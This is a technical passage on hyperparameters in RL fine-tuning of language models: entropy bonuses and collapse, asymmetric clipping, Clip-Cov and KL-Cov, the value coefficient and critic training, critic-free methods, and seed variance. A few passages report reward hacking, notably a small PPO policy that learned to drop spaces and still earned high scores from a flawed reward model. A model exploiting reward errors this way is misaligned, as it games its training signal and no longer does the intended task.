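Real runs take time to approach the ideal policy, because a pretrained model gives nonsense tokens almost no probability. The entropy bonus raises a rare token's logit at a rate of α p (log(1/p) − H), which is roughly proportional to p. The probability of nonsense therefore grows slowly at first and then accelerates, which may be why some runs look stable for a long time before they fail.

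Shen bounds how much reward the bonus can cost. With a single best response, the part of the bound due to the bonus is

α × response length × log( number of possible tokens ).

The bound is 460α for a game with 100 steps and 100 actions, and 11,500α for 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. It may be loose, but a small simulation showed the same tendency. With 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

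The other reason is that the pressure on entropy changes during training. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers. The advantages in those groups are zero, so the entropy bonus acts on those prompts with no reward to oppose it. A coefficient that balanced the reward at the start can be too large later. In one of Shen's runs, GRPO with a constant α kept entropy steady at first, but after step 200 entropy fluctuated wildly and performance stopped improving.

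The best α also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and several entropy coefficients. Raising the coefficient improved test accuracy and made responses longer on hard competition problems, but it reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both datasets while response length rose sharply, which they interpret as a sign of entropy explosion.

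### Five versions of a search agent

Verma encountered most of these failures one after another while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. His later versions used asymmetric clipping, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, and Clip-Cov, which skips some of the updates that reduce entropy most.

| Version | Entropy control | What happened |
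|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| v2 | Large bonus | Entropy exploded and the output became noise |
| v3 | Smaller bonus | No stable setting |
| v4 | Asymmetric clipping | Entropy collapsed later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov and asymmetric clipping | Entropy settled near 0.73, then drifted to about 0.64 by step 750 |

Verma's two accounts of v3 differ. Verma reports in the main text that lowering the coefficient brings the collapse back, but in an appendix that entropy still explodes, though more slowly and after a temporary peak in accuracy.

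This is weak evidence for any one method. Each setting had a single run, and Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, where the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. At its peak, v5 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. It was still the best of the five versions. His log lists both Clip-Cov and a reward that depends on correctness for v5, so Clip-Cov may not be the only reason v5 did best.

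### Adapting the coefficient

A controller can adjust α to keep entropy near a target, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to keep the divergence near one. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) uses a target of 0.2 nats. A stored coefficient c starts at 0, rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target, and falls by 0.005 after each step above it. The loss uses

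α = c if entropy is at or below 0.2, and α = 0 otherwise.

Switching the entropy bonus off when entropy is above the target prevents the bonus alone from making entropy explode. With this control, the 7-billion-parameter maths model's entropy mostly stayed above 0.2, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily.

The published rule has a flaw, though the code may correct it. If entropy stays above the target for the first 100 steps, c falls to −0.5. When entropy then drops below the target, α is negative and pushes entropy down further until c returns to zero, which takes another 100 steps.

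Zhang, Yuan and colleagues avoid this by never letting the coefficient fall below zero. They also set the target as a fraction of the run's initial entropy, because initial entropy varies a lot with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. A target of 0.2 nats might be most of one model's initial entropy but a small part of another's.

Their method, adaptive entropy regularisation (AER), gives harder questions a larger bonus. If g is the share of correct answers in a question's group and ρ is a chosen threshold, the question's coefficient is

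α × max( 0, ρ − g ) / ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, a question with one correct answer in eight gets a bonus of 0.75α, while a question with four or more gets none. This matches their finding that a bonus helps on hard problems and hurts on easy ones. The bonus is also zero when every answer is correct and the reward has no influence.

Shen's method, AEnt, also addresses the size of the vocabulary. At each position it keeps only the policy's most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the entropy H̃ of the resulting distribution. If three tokens remain, the bonus is largest when the policy splits its probability evenly among those three, instead of among 100,000. In the simulation, this version helped even when 5 or fewer actions were optimal. It cannot help the policy find a good token outside the chosen set, but such tokens should be rare in a pretrained model.

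AEnt keeps H̃ within a band instead of at a single target:

α ← α + ξ max( 0, H_low − H̃ ) − ξ max( 0, H̃ − H_high ),

where ξ is the adjustment rate and fixed limits apply to α. Inside the band, α does not change. Outside it, the adjustment grows with the distance, whereas the other two controllers always move by the same amount. Shen reports that AEnt consistently beat its baselines on maths benchmarks, while an ordinary entropy bonus barely improved on GRPO.

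### Asymmetric clipping

Clipping affects entropy even without an entropy bonus. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the upper limit never affects it. Ordinary clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens with positive advantages but not likely ones.

*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. If a token's probability rose to its limit in every batch, it could climb from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

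The lower limit instead keeps entropy higher, because it stops updates from making unlikely tokens even less likely. In maths experiments, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested different clipping limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 prevented entropy collapse and even increased entropy. Loosening the lower limit to 0.28 caused the worst collapse, and tightening it to 0.12 made the collapse milder. Making more updates on each batch amplified the change in either direction, so a clipping range that works with one update per batch may not work with four. The extra updates also raised training rewards, but average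 accuracy on maths tests improved by less than one percentage point.

Asymmetric clipping loosens a limit but sets no target for entropy. That may be why it delayed the collapse in Verma's v4 but caused a steady rise in entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, the higher limit prevented collapse, but performance still stalled later. Early in training, the high-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By steps 80 to 200 they were mostly stock words such as "so" and "let", so the remaining entropy no longer reflected a search for different solutions.

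### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues found that a few tokens account for a disproportionate share of the covariance, and they restrict the updates on those tokens alone. Each sampled token i gets the score

( log pᵢ − average log p ) × ( Aᵢ − average A ).

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Clip-Cov, which randomly picks a few of the tokens whose scores lie between two bounds and removes their gradients. Verma's v5 used bounds of 1 and 5 and removed about two tokens in every 10,000.

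The formula suggests that, when entropy is low, most of these tokens do not fit Verma's description of them as tokens about which the policy is already too confident. For example, if the average entropy is 0.3 nats (an average log-probability of −0.3) and 4 of 16 answers are correct, a token with a probability near 1 in a correct answer scores 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52, below the lower bound. A token with a probability of 5% in a wrong answer scores (−3.0 + 0.3) × (−0.58) = 1.6, within the bounds. In that case, Clip-Cov mainly protects unlikely tokens from penalties, much like a tighter lower clipping limit.

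KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring tokens and adds a KL penalty to them instead of removing their gradients. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives typical settings of 0.02% of tokens and a coefficient of 1. That coefficient is not comparable with β, because the penalty applies to very few tokens and measures distance from the policy that sampled the batch, not from the reference model.

The table shows average accuracy in two sets of experiments. The Qwen2.5 results are Cui and colleagues' own, from verl's *Recipe* (2025), and cover seven benchmarks. The Qwen3 results come from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues and cover four benchmarks, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

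| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| GRPO with asymmetric clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 51.3 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 55.0 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| GRPO with AER | – | – | 51.1 | 55.4 |

Every method beat plain GRPO in every column. The order among them is less certain, since KL-Cov beat Clip-Cov in one team's experiments but did much worse than it in the other's. Each team also found that one of its own methods worked best, and AER's lead over Clip-Cov is only 1.0 and 0.4 points.

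Cui and colleagues found that an ordinary entropy bonus and a KL penalty against the reference model were both ineffective. A KL penalty helped in *Scaling Up RL*, however, perhaps because that project also replaced the reference model periodically.

Clip-Cov can fail badly in long runs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov that solved 60.8% of the MATH500 benchmark at step 3,600 but only 0.2% 400 steps later, and never recovered. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every answer was then wrong, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to remove. Clip-Cov only removes gradients, whereas an entropy bonus or a KL penalty would still have acted on the policy at that point, though not necessarily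 in a useful direction.

Wang, Xie and colleagues derive a similar filter from their own formula. The filter drops tokens whose score S is too many standard deviations from the batch average. It has separate limits on each side, so it can restrain a rise in entropy as well as a fall. S depends only on the policy's probabilities, not on the advantage. In their experiments, the filter stabilises entropy.

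### Whether entropy itself matters

Cui and colleagues' curve suggests that a policy trades entropy for accuracy. But they fitted it to runs without measures to keep entropy from falling, so it doesn't show what happens when such measures are used.

Jin and colleagues tested this with the Skywork controller, using the model's entropy before training as the target. Entropy dropped sharply, then returned to the target and fluctuated around it. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising, so the policy became more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy. A run with no entropy control improved quickly at first, but then levelled off and was overtaken by the controlled run.

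This is better evidence than a correlation because the controller changed entropy directly, but it comes from one model on one benchmark. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also intervened, by sweeping the entropy bonus, and found that a larger bonus improved accuracy on hard problems and reduced it on easy ones. Extra entropy seems to help when the policy still has to find solutions it rarely produces.

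The correlation between entropy and accuracy varies widely across benchmarks. Jin and colleagues measured it during training on maths, using average accuracy over 64 attempts. The rank correlation was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME problems and 0.05 on the 2025 ones. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it was −0.89, so accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower. Entropy and accuracy both change as training goes on, so they can be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other.

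Entropy tracked the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts more closely on several maths benchmarks, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.59 on MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva. This makes sense because extra attempts help only if they differ. Low entropy was also associated with overconfidence. After GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed. An α of 0.001 or 0.002 reduced this effect, and an α of −0.001 made it worse.

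A model can still be accurate when its entropy is low. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that used low entropy as the only reward, without correct answers, and matched or beat GRPO trained with them. Rewarding only low entropy can work only while the model's most confident answers tend to be right.

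Steady entropy does not guarantee learning either. Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter coding agent, whose entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps while its outputs shrank to about four tokens. The next version used Clip-Cov and a KL penalty and did not collapse. A later version was stable up to step 146 but did not learn, which he attributes to tasks too hard for a model of that size.

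Lu suspects that entropy collapse is often a symptom of poor data, unstable training or a badly designed reward, and that fixing those problems would keep entropy healthy without explicit control. He cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no explicit entropy control. Its KL penalty still gives it a small entropy bonus, though.

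## The value coefficient

The value coefficient c₁ weights the critic's prediction error in PPO's loss. When the critic and the policy share parameters, c₁ can determine whether the policy collapses early in training. When their parameters are separate, c₁ matters far less than the critic's initialization, its learning rate and λ.

### How the critic's errors reach the policy

Suppose the critic's prediction before token t is too high by eₜ. Putting that into the formula for the advantage gives an error of

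−eₜ + (1 − λ)( eₜ₊₁ + λ eₜ₊₂ + λ² eₜ₊₃ + … ).

The first term, −eₜ, is an error in the baseline, so it adds only noise. The later errors are more harmful because they depend on which token the policy picked. Suppose tokens A and B are equally good, but the critic overestimates the value of the text after A by one point for the next 20 tokens. At λ = 0.95, the advantage of A is 0.64 too high every time the policy samples it, so a larger batch doesn't average the error out. At λ = 0.99 the error is 0.18, and at λ = 1 it is zero.

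The drawback of λ = 1 is noise. The advantage becomes the final reward minus the critic's current prediction, so each token gets the credit or blame for everything that happens after it. A lower λ removes much of that noise by using the critic's later predictions instead.

### Shared and separate networks

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues compared that design with two separate networks, and the separate networks earned clearly more reward. They attribute this to early value updates partly destroying the pretrained policy. A value function that starts out badly wrong has large gradients, and in a shared network those gradients change the same parameters that produce fluent text.

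c₁ sets the terms of this contest. If it is too small, the critic learns slowly and the advantages stay noisy, and if it is too large, the shared layers change to predict reward at the expense of the policy. The right value also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward roughly doubles the early value gradient, while whitened advantages keep the policy gradient the same, so the effective c₁ doubles.

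Tuning c₁ does not remove the other constraints of sharing a network between the policy and the value function. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) notes that a shared network practically forces both objectives to use the same data the same number of times, although value training often tolerates much more reuse. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same problem with batch sizes and numbers of epochs.

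Sharing layers still saves memory, and some recent projects do it with precautions. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) adds a small value head to the language model it trains to use tools. It first trains the critic alone, with a learning rate ten times smaller for the shared layers than for the head. Without this warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. The paper attributes the drop to random early gradients corrupting the shared layers. The critic was also much less accurate without the warm-up, so the drop probably reflects both the corrupted layers and the poorer value estimates.

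With separate networks, Adam cancels nearly all of c₁'s effect. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm has no c₁ because it updates the two networks separately. The size of the critic's steps then depends on its learning rate rather than c₁, and doubling that rate doubles the steps.

*T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, measured the effect of this learning rate with the critic's explained variance,

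EV = 1 − variance of (R − V) / variance of R.

A perfect critic has an EV of 1, and one that always predicts the same number has an EV of 0. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, EV rose from −39 to 0.11 when the critic's learning rate went from 10 to 20 times the policy's. A ratio of 30 shortened the critic's warm-up further. The main run used a ratio of 15, with learning rates of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 10⁻⁶ for the policy.

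Other projects choose smaller ratios. The critic's learning rate is ten times the policy's in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), five times in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) and twice in *VAPO* (2025), which says the critic has to keep up with a changing policy. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gave the critic half the policy's rate. These projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which ratio is best.

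### Joint gradient clipping

Separate policy and value networks can still interfere with each other if the code clips their gradients together. This clipping, which is unrelated to PPO's clipping of probability ratios, shrinks every entry of the combined gradient by the same factor when the gradient's length exceeds a limit.

Suppose the policy and value function are separate networks whose gradients are clipped together to a maximum norm of 1. The policy gradient has a norm of 0.5, so it would not be clipped on its own. The value gradient has a norm of 10 before it is multiplied by c₁. The two gradients are at right angles because they involve different parameters, so their combined norm is √(0.5² + (10c₁)²). With c₁ = 0.1 the combined norm is 1.12, and clipping multiplies the policy gradient by 0.89. With c₁ = 1 the combined norm is 10.01, and clipping multiplies the policy gradient by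 0.10.

| Norm of the value gradient | Policy's factor at c₁ = 0.1 | Policy's factor at c₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

If the factor stayed at 0.10 for the whole run, Adam would cancel it out. But value gradients tend to be largest at the start, when the critic is least accurate. As their norm falls from 10 to 1, the factor at c₁ = 1 grows ninefold, and the policy's updates are too large until Adam's average of squared gradients adjusts. A sudden spike in value error shrinks the factor, so that batch of responses has almost no effect.

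At c₁ = 0.1 the factor stays between 0.89 and 1. A small c₁ can therefore make a run more stable even when the policy and value networks share no parameters, though clipping each network's gradient separately is a more direct fix.

### Starting and warming up the critic

Stiennon and colleagues kept the policy and critic in separate networks, which let them start the critic as a copy of the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* did the same, using a 6-billion-parameter critic for policies of every size. Huang and colleagues also do this, and argue that it greatly improves the policy's first gradients.

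The copied reward model still needs training as a critic, because its outputs are meaningful only at the final token and a critic has to predict the final score at every token.

Several teams therefore train the critic alone before the policy moves. Qwen's team did this for 50 steps so that the critic could adapt to whichever reward model they were using, and *Probing Preference Representations* did it for 30. *T1* used a full pass over its 15,000 warm-up tasks. The EV of its warmed-up critic was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86, whereas the EV of a critic trained without warm-up began at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. The two runs differed in their tasks and rewards too, so the warm-up may not explain the whole gap.

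An explained variance of −33.6 is worse than having no critic. *T1* uses λ = 1, so the advantage is R − V, and its variance is 34.6 times what it would be with a constant baseline. Whitening would scale the advantages to unit variance, but it would shrink the useful signal along with the noise.

*EVPO* (2026) tested this directly on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. One version replaced the critic's predictions with the batch's average return for the first 25 or 50 steps, roughly the period when EV was negative. In another, the critic trained alone for 200 steps. Both versions outperformed ordinary PPO.

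Replacing the reward model midway through a project makes the critic inaccurate again. In a summarisation experiment, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a high value loss for about the first 20,000 samples after each replacement. This may be why replacing the reward model every 10,000 samples gave significantly worse results than replacing it less often.

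PPO code often also clips the critic's predictions. In the form that *VinePPO* (2024) gives, the loss for one token is

max( (V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε′, V_old + ε′) − R)² ).

In the four-token example from the start, the critic predicted 3.90 for token 1 and its target was 4.46. With ε′ = 0.2, the value used by Huang and colleagues, the gradient for that token becomes zero once the prediction passes 4.10. Unlike the policy's ε, which limits a ratio, ε′ is in reward points, so 0.2 is a fifth of the range for a reward of 0 or 1 but a tight limit for a reward model whose scores run from −5 to 12. Clipping can also make a bad critic slower to correct, since closing a gap of 5 points at 0.2 per batch takes about 25 batches.

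### Critic failure in long reasoning

The standard critic set-up failed when researchers applied PPO to long chains of reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with a checkable reward. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues trace part of the problem to starting the critic from a reward model. Such a critic gives lower values to earlier tokens because the response looks less complete there, so its predictions rise along the response even when nothing has improved. Suppose they rise by 0.01 per token. At λ = 0.95, this adds 0.20 to the advantage of an early token, but only 0.08 to that of a token ten places from the end. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and Yuan and colleagues believe this shortened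 the responses.

Setting λ = 0.95 also means that most of a long response receives almost none of the final reward directly. A token 100 places before the end receives it with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so an early token gets almost the same advantage whether the answer is right or wrong. The critic's training targets usually use the same λ, so training can't easily correct the critic's errors either.

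The proposed remedy, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), trains the critic on responses from the fixed starting policy until its predictions are good. It also sets λ to 1 for the critic's targets and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
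| GRPO | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

The policy benefits from a λ just below 1, even when the reward arrives only at the end. Accuracy also varied with the length of the critic's pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, it was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150, though such differences could also be noise between runs.

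*VAPO*, also from ByteDance, combined these ideas with several others. It scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for ordinary PPO, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The score depends heavily on the critic. Removing critic pretraining alone lowered it to 11, and removing only the separate λ for the critic lowered it to 33. Removing any one of the four changes unrelated to the critic or λ lowered it by no more than 14 points.

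*VAPO* also adapts the policy's λ to the length l of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l).

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the advantage depends mainly on the next 5% of the response, however long the response is. In a 10,000-token response, almost none of the final reward reaches the first tokens directly, because 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about two in a billion. The training signal for early tokens still comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions, which probably explains why an unprepared critic was so damaging.

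*Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained a critic without these methods and also avoided the collapse, using PPO with λ = 1 throughout. However, *VAPO* describes those results as only comparable with those of critic-free training.

### New kinds of critic

A critic with a reasonable average error may still be poor at identifying which step of a solution went wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, checked this by sampling many continuations from points along a response and counting how often they succeeded. In one response, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the PPO critic predicted a rise of 4 points. Across all responses, the critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance, with 50.3% accuracy early in training and 45.9% at the end.

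Their critic predicts the change at each token and adds up the changes, instead of predicting every value afresh. With a right-or-wrong reward, Bayes' rule justifies the addition, because each token shifts the log-odds of success by

log( probability of the token in successful responses / its probability in failed ones ).

The method beat PPO's average maths score by 7.0 points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter one. In a test with a fixed policy, the new critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. That improvement is small, so some of the gain in maths scores may come from something other than better tracking, such as steadier predictions.

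Other projects changed different parts of the critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces squared-error regression with classification. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps predictions within the known range of the reward, uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and can give the critic a reference answer that the policy doesn't receive. Its method matched or exceeded group-based methods while using one response per prompt. That comparison used equal numbers of responses, so it doesn't count the compute used to train the critic.

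### A critic trained once and frozen

In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the critic before the policy and then freeze it. Their method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), also drops the reward model. The critic learns from the preference data that would otherwise train the reward model. Once frozen, it supplies the policy's entire training signal, so c₁ and the critic's learning rate no longer affect policy training. They argue that an online critic learns only from the reward model's scores, so it adds no information beyond the preference data.

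That is true of information about human preferences, but the value of an unfinished response also depends on which policy finishes it. A half-solved problem may have a value of 0.9 under a strong policy and 0.1 under a weak one. DVPO tries to allow for this by giving the critic sample answers from the policy, but the critic itself cannot adapt as the policy changes.

Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.3 for PPO and 34.1 for GRPO. Starting from a model the team had fine-tuned, its lead over PPO was only 0.1 points. DVPO used 30–40% less memory and 30–45% less training time.

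The frozen critic was also more accurate than PPO's critic on held-out preference data, at 68.1% against 60.6%. This test somewhat favours the frozen critic, because PPO's critic learns to predict scores for its own policy's responses and the test responses came from other models. Because the policy trains against a fixed network, it can presumably learn to exploit that network's errors, as it can with a reward model.

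### Training without a critic

GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) remove the critic. RLOO compares each response with the average reward of the others for the same prompt. If one of four responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get −0.33. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes RLOO as an unbiased, low-variance method that consistently beat PPO in alignment experiments.

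Training without a critic saves memory and removes the need to set the critic's learning rate, its warm-up and λ, but the policy has to generate several responses per prompt. All the tokens in a response also share one advantage, so if a solution is sound until one false claim near the end, training lowers the probability of the sound steps as well. Other samples can correct this on average, but that requires more samples.

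Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the batch size, according to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. Since Adam largely ignores the size of a gradient, they ask how closely its direction matches the true one. For a batch of B responses, the expected match (the cosine of the angle) is roughly

a / √(1 + ν/B),

where a is the match that an unlimited batch would reach and ν measures noise. A critic lowers ν, but its bias can also lower a.

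In an invented example, PPO has a = 0.8 and ν = 200, and GRPO has a = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 responses, PPO's match is 0.39 and GRPO's is 0.25. The two are equal at about 1,200 responses, and with 4,096 GRPO's match is higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.78.

Their experiments, more than 1,200 runs in all, followed this pattern. On maths with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO generally led at small batches. GRPO matched the PPO version that relied least on its critic from 256 responses per update, and overtook the version that relied most on it from about 1,000. On longer terminal tasks, GRPO needed about 2,000 responses per update to match PPO. In the longest runs of a simulated robot, two of three PPO versions were still ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 65,536.

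When the compute used to train the critic is included, PPO was worthwhile mainly at small compute budgets. Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy and, for maths, pretrained them, advantages that many critics lack. An ordinary critic might lose its lead at a smaller batch size, particularly without pretraining. The terminal experiments used only one training seed.

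## Why the same settings give different results

Two teams can use the same β, α and c₁ and end up with very different models, partly because of chance during training. The learning rate, the length of the run and small details of the code also change how strongly a coefficient acts, and noisy tests can make equally good models look different.

### Chance during training

A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, which determine the order of the prompts, the sampled tokens and the starting values of any new layers. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β reached quite different divergences. They called randomness between training runs the largest source of variance in their human evaluations, but drew no error bars because they had no estimate of it.

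In their summarisation results on Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 human labels beat one trained with 15,000 in 79% of comparisons, but beat one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. Each comparison covered 1,024 posts, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the choice of posts can't explain the 40% result. The team suspected noise, and an unlucky training run seems a likelier cause than harm from the extra labels.

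Huang and colleagues published their failed runs along with the successful ones. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each, repeating fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO for every seed. All three stages used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. PPO ran for a million summaries, about 8.6 passes through the prompts, with β = 0.05. GPT-3.5 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

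The best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of these comparisons, and both larger sizes did better than a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The judge tended to favour longer summaries, but PPO also beat the fine-tuned models at equal length. But at 1 billion parameters, two runs reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and won less than 20% of the time. One of them learned to leave out spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce)".

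These two runs did better on the training objective than the other runs, with higher reward even after the KL penalty. At 85 nats that penalty is 4.25 points, more than two standard deviations of the 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores, so those models must have given the garbled text very high scores.

The quality of the reward models explains the failures better than differences in the scale of their scores. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. A policy can exploit a reward model's error only after it happens to sample a response that triggers the error. Training then reinforces that response quickly, which is probably why some seeds failed completely and others didn't. Each seed had its own reward model, so the scale of the scores could have differed between runs,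 but their spread varied by only about 5% between seeds at this size, compared with 15% at 2.8 billion parameters, where the team reports no such failure.

### All-or-nothing runs

Chance can similarly decide whether a policy learns a useful skill. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the best move after the key fails a few times is to switch tools. The team made switching rare in the pretraining text, then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for solving the puzzle in time.

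Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. A group of attempts can teach the policy to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The team calculated from the starting model how many such groups, D, a run should expect. The chance that a run learns the skill is then roughly

1 − exp( −exp( 3.47 log₁₀ D − 5.75 ) ).

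This gives about 10% for 10 successful groups, 50% for 35 and 90% for 80. Near 35, two runs with identical settings have opposite outcomes half the time. A researcher comparing two equally good recipes with one run each would therefore see an apparent winner half the time.

Many runs are far less erratic. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and repeated its main runs with three seeds. On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Other measures from the same experiments varied more. For example, one failure rate was 49.0% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

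*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite result from fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times. The seed changed test scores more than any change to the data or recipe did, although the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, every time. The model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, which may amplify small differences. The finding also concerns fine-tuning in general rather than reinforcement learning in particular.

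The spread between seeds determines how many runs a fair comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two recipes, the usual formula gives about

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

runs of each. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point gain takes 16 runs of each recipe. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 100.

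### Why training length changes what β does

Most runs stop before they reach the ideal policy for their β, and how far they get depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose each update changes the log-odds between two responses in proportion to their reward gap Δr, minus β times the change so far. Let s be the learning rate times the number of steps, in suitable units. By the end of the run, the log-odds have changed by

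(Δr/β) × (1 − e^(−βs)).

The ideal policy changes them by Δr/β. The run therefore ends at the ideal policy for a larger coefficient,

effective β = β / (1 − e^(−βs)).

| Configured β | Effective β at s = 10 | Effective β at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

In the shorter run, raising β from 0 to 0.05 increases the effective coefficient by only about a quarter, so β might seem to hardly matter in a sweep. In the run ten times as long, the same change increases it fivefold. In this model, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps.

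Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured the effective coefficient in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen language model. They trained it to choose which of seven safety tests to run next, with a fixed reward for each choice. With so few choices, they could estimate the policy's probabilities directly from 4,096 samples in each situation. Training had eight rounds, and each round used the latest policy as its reference model. The nominal coefficient after m rounds is therefore β/m, as in the earlier formula for resets.

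Their method uses a property of ideal policies. If π₁ and π₂ are the ideal policies for β₁ and β₂, then

KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = (1/β₂ − 1/β₁) × (average reward of π₂ − average reward of π₁).

In the earlier example with three responses, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average reward by 0.57 points, and the two divergences also sum to 0.57 nats. Their ratio is 1, which equals the increase in 1/β. We can therefore measure rewards and divergences during training to find which β the policy's behaviour corresponds to.

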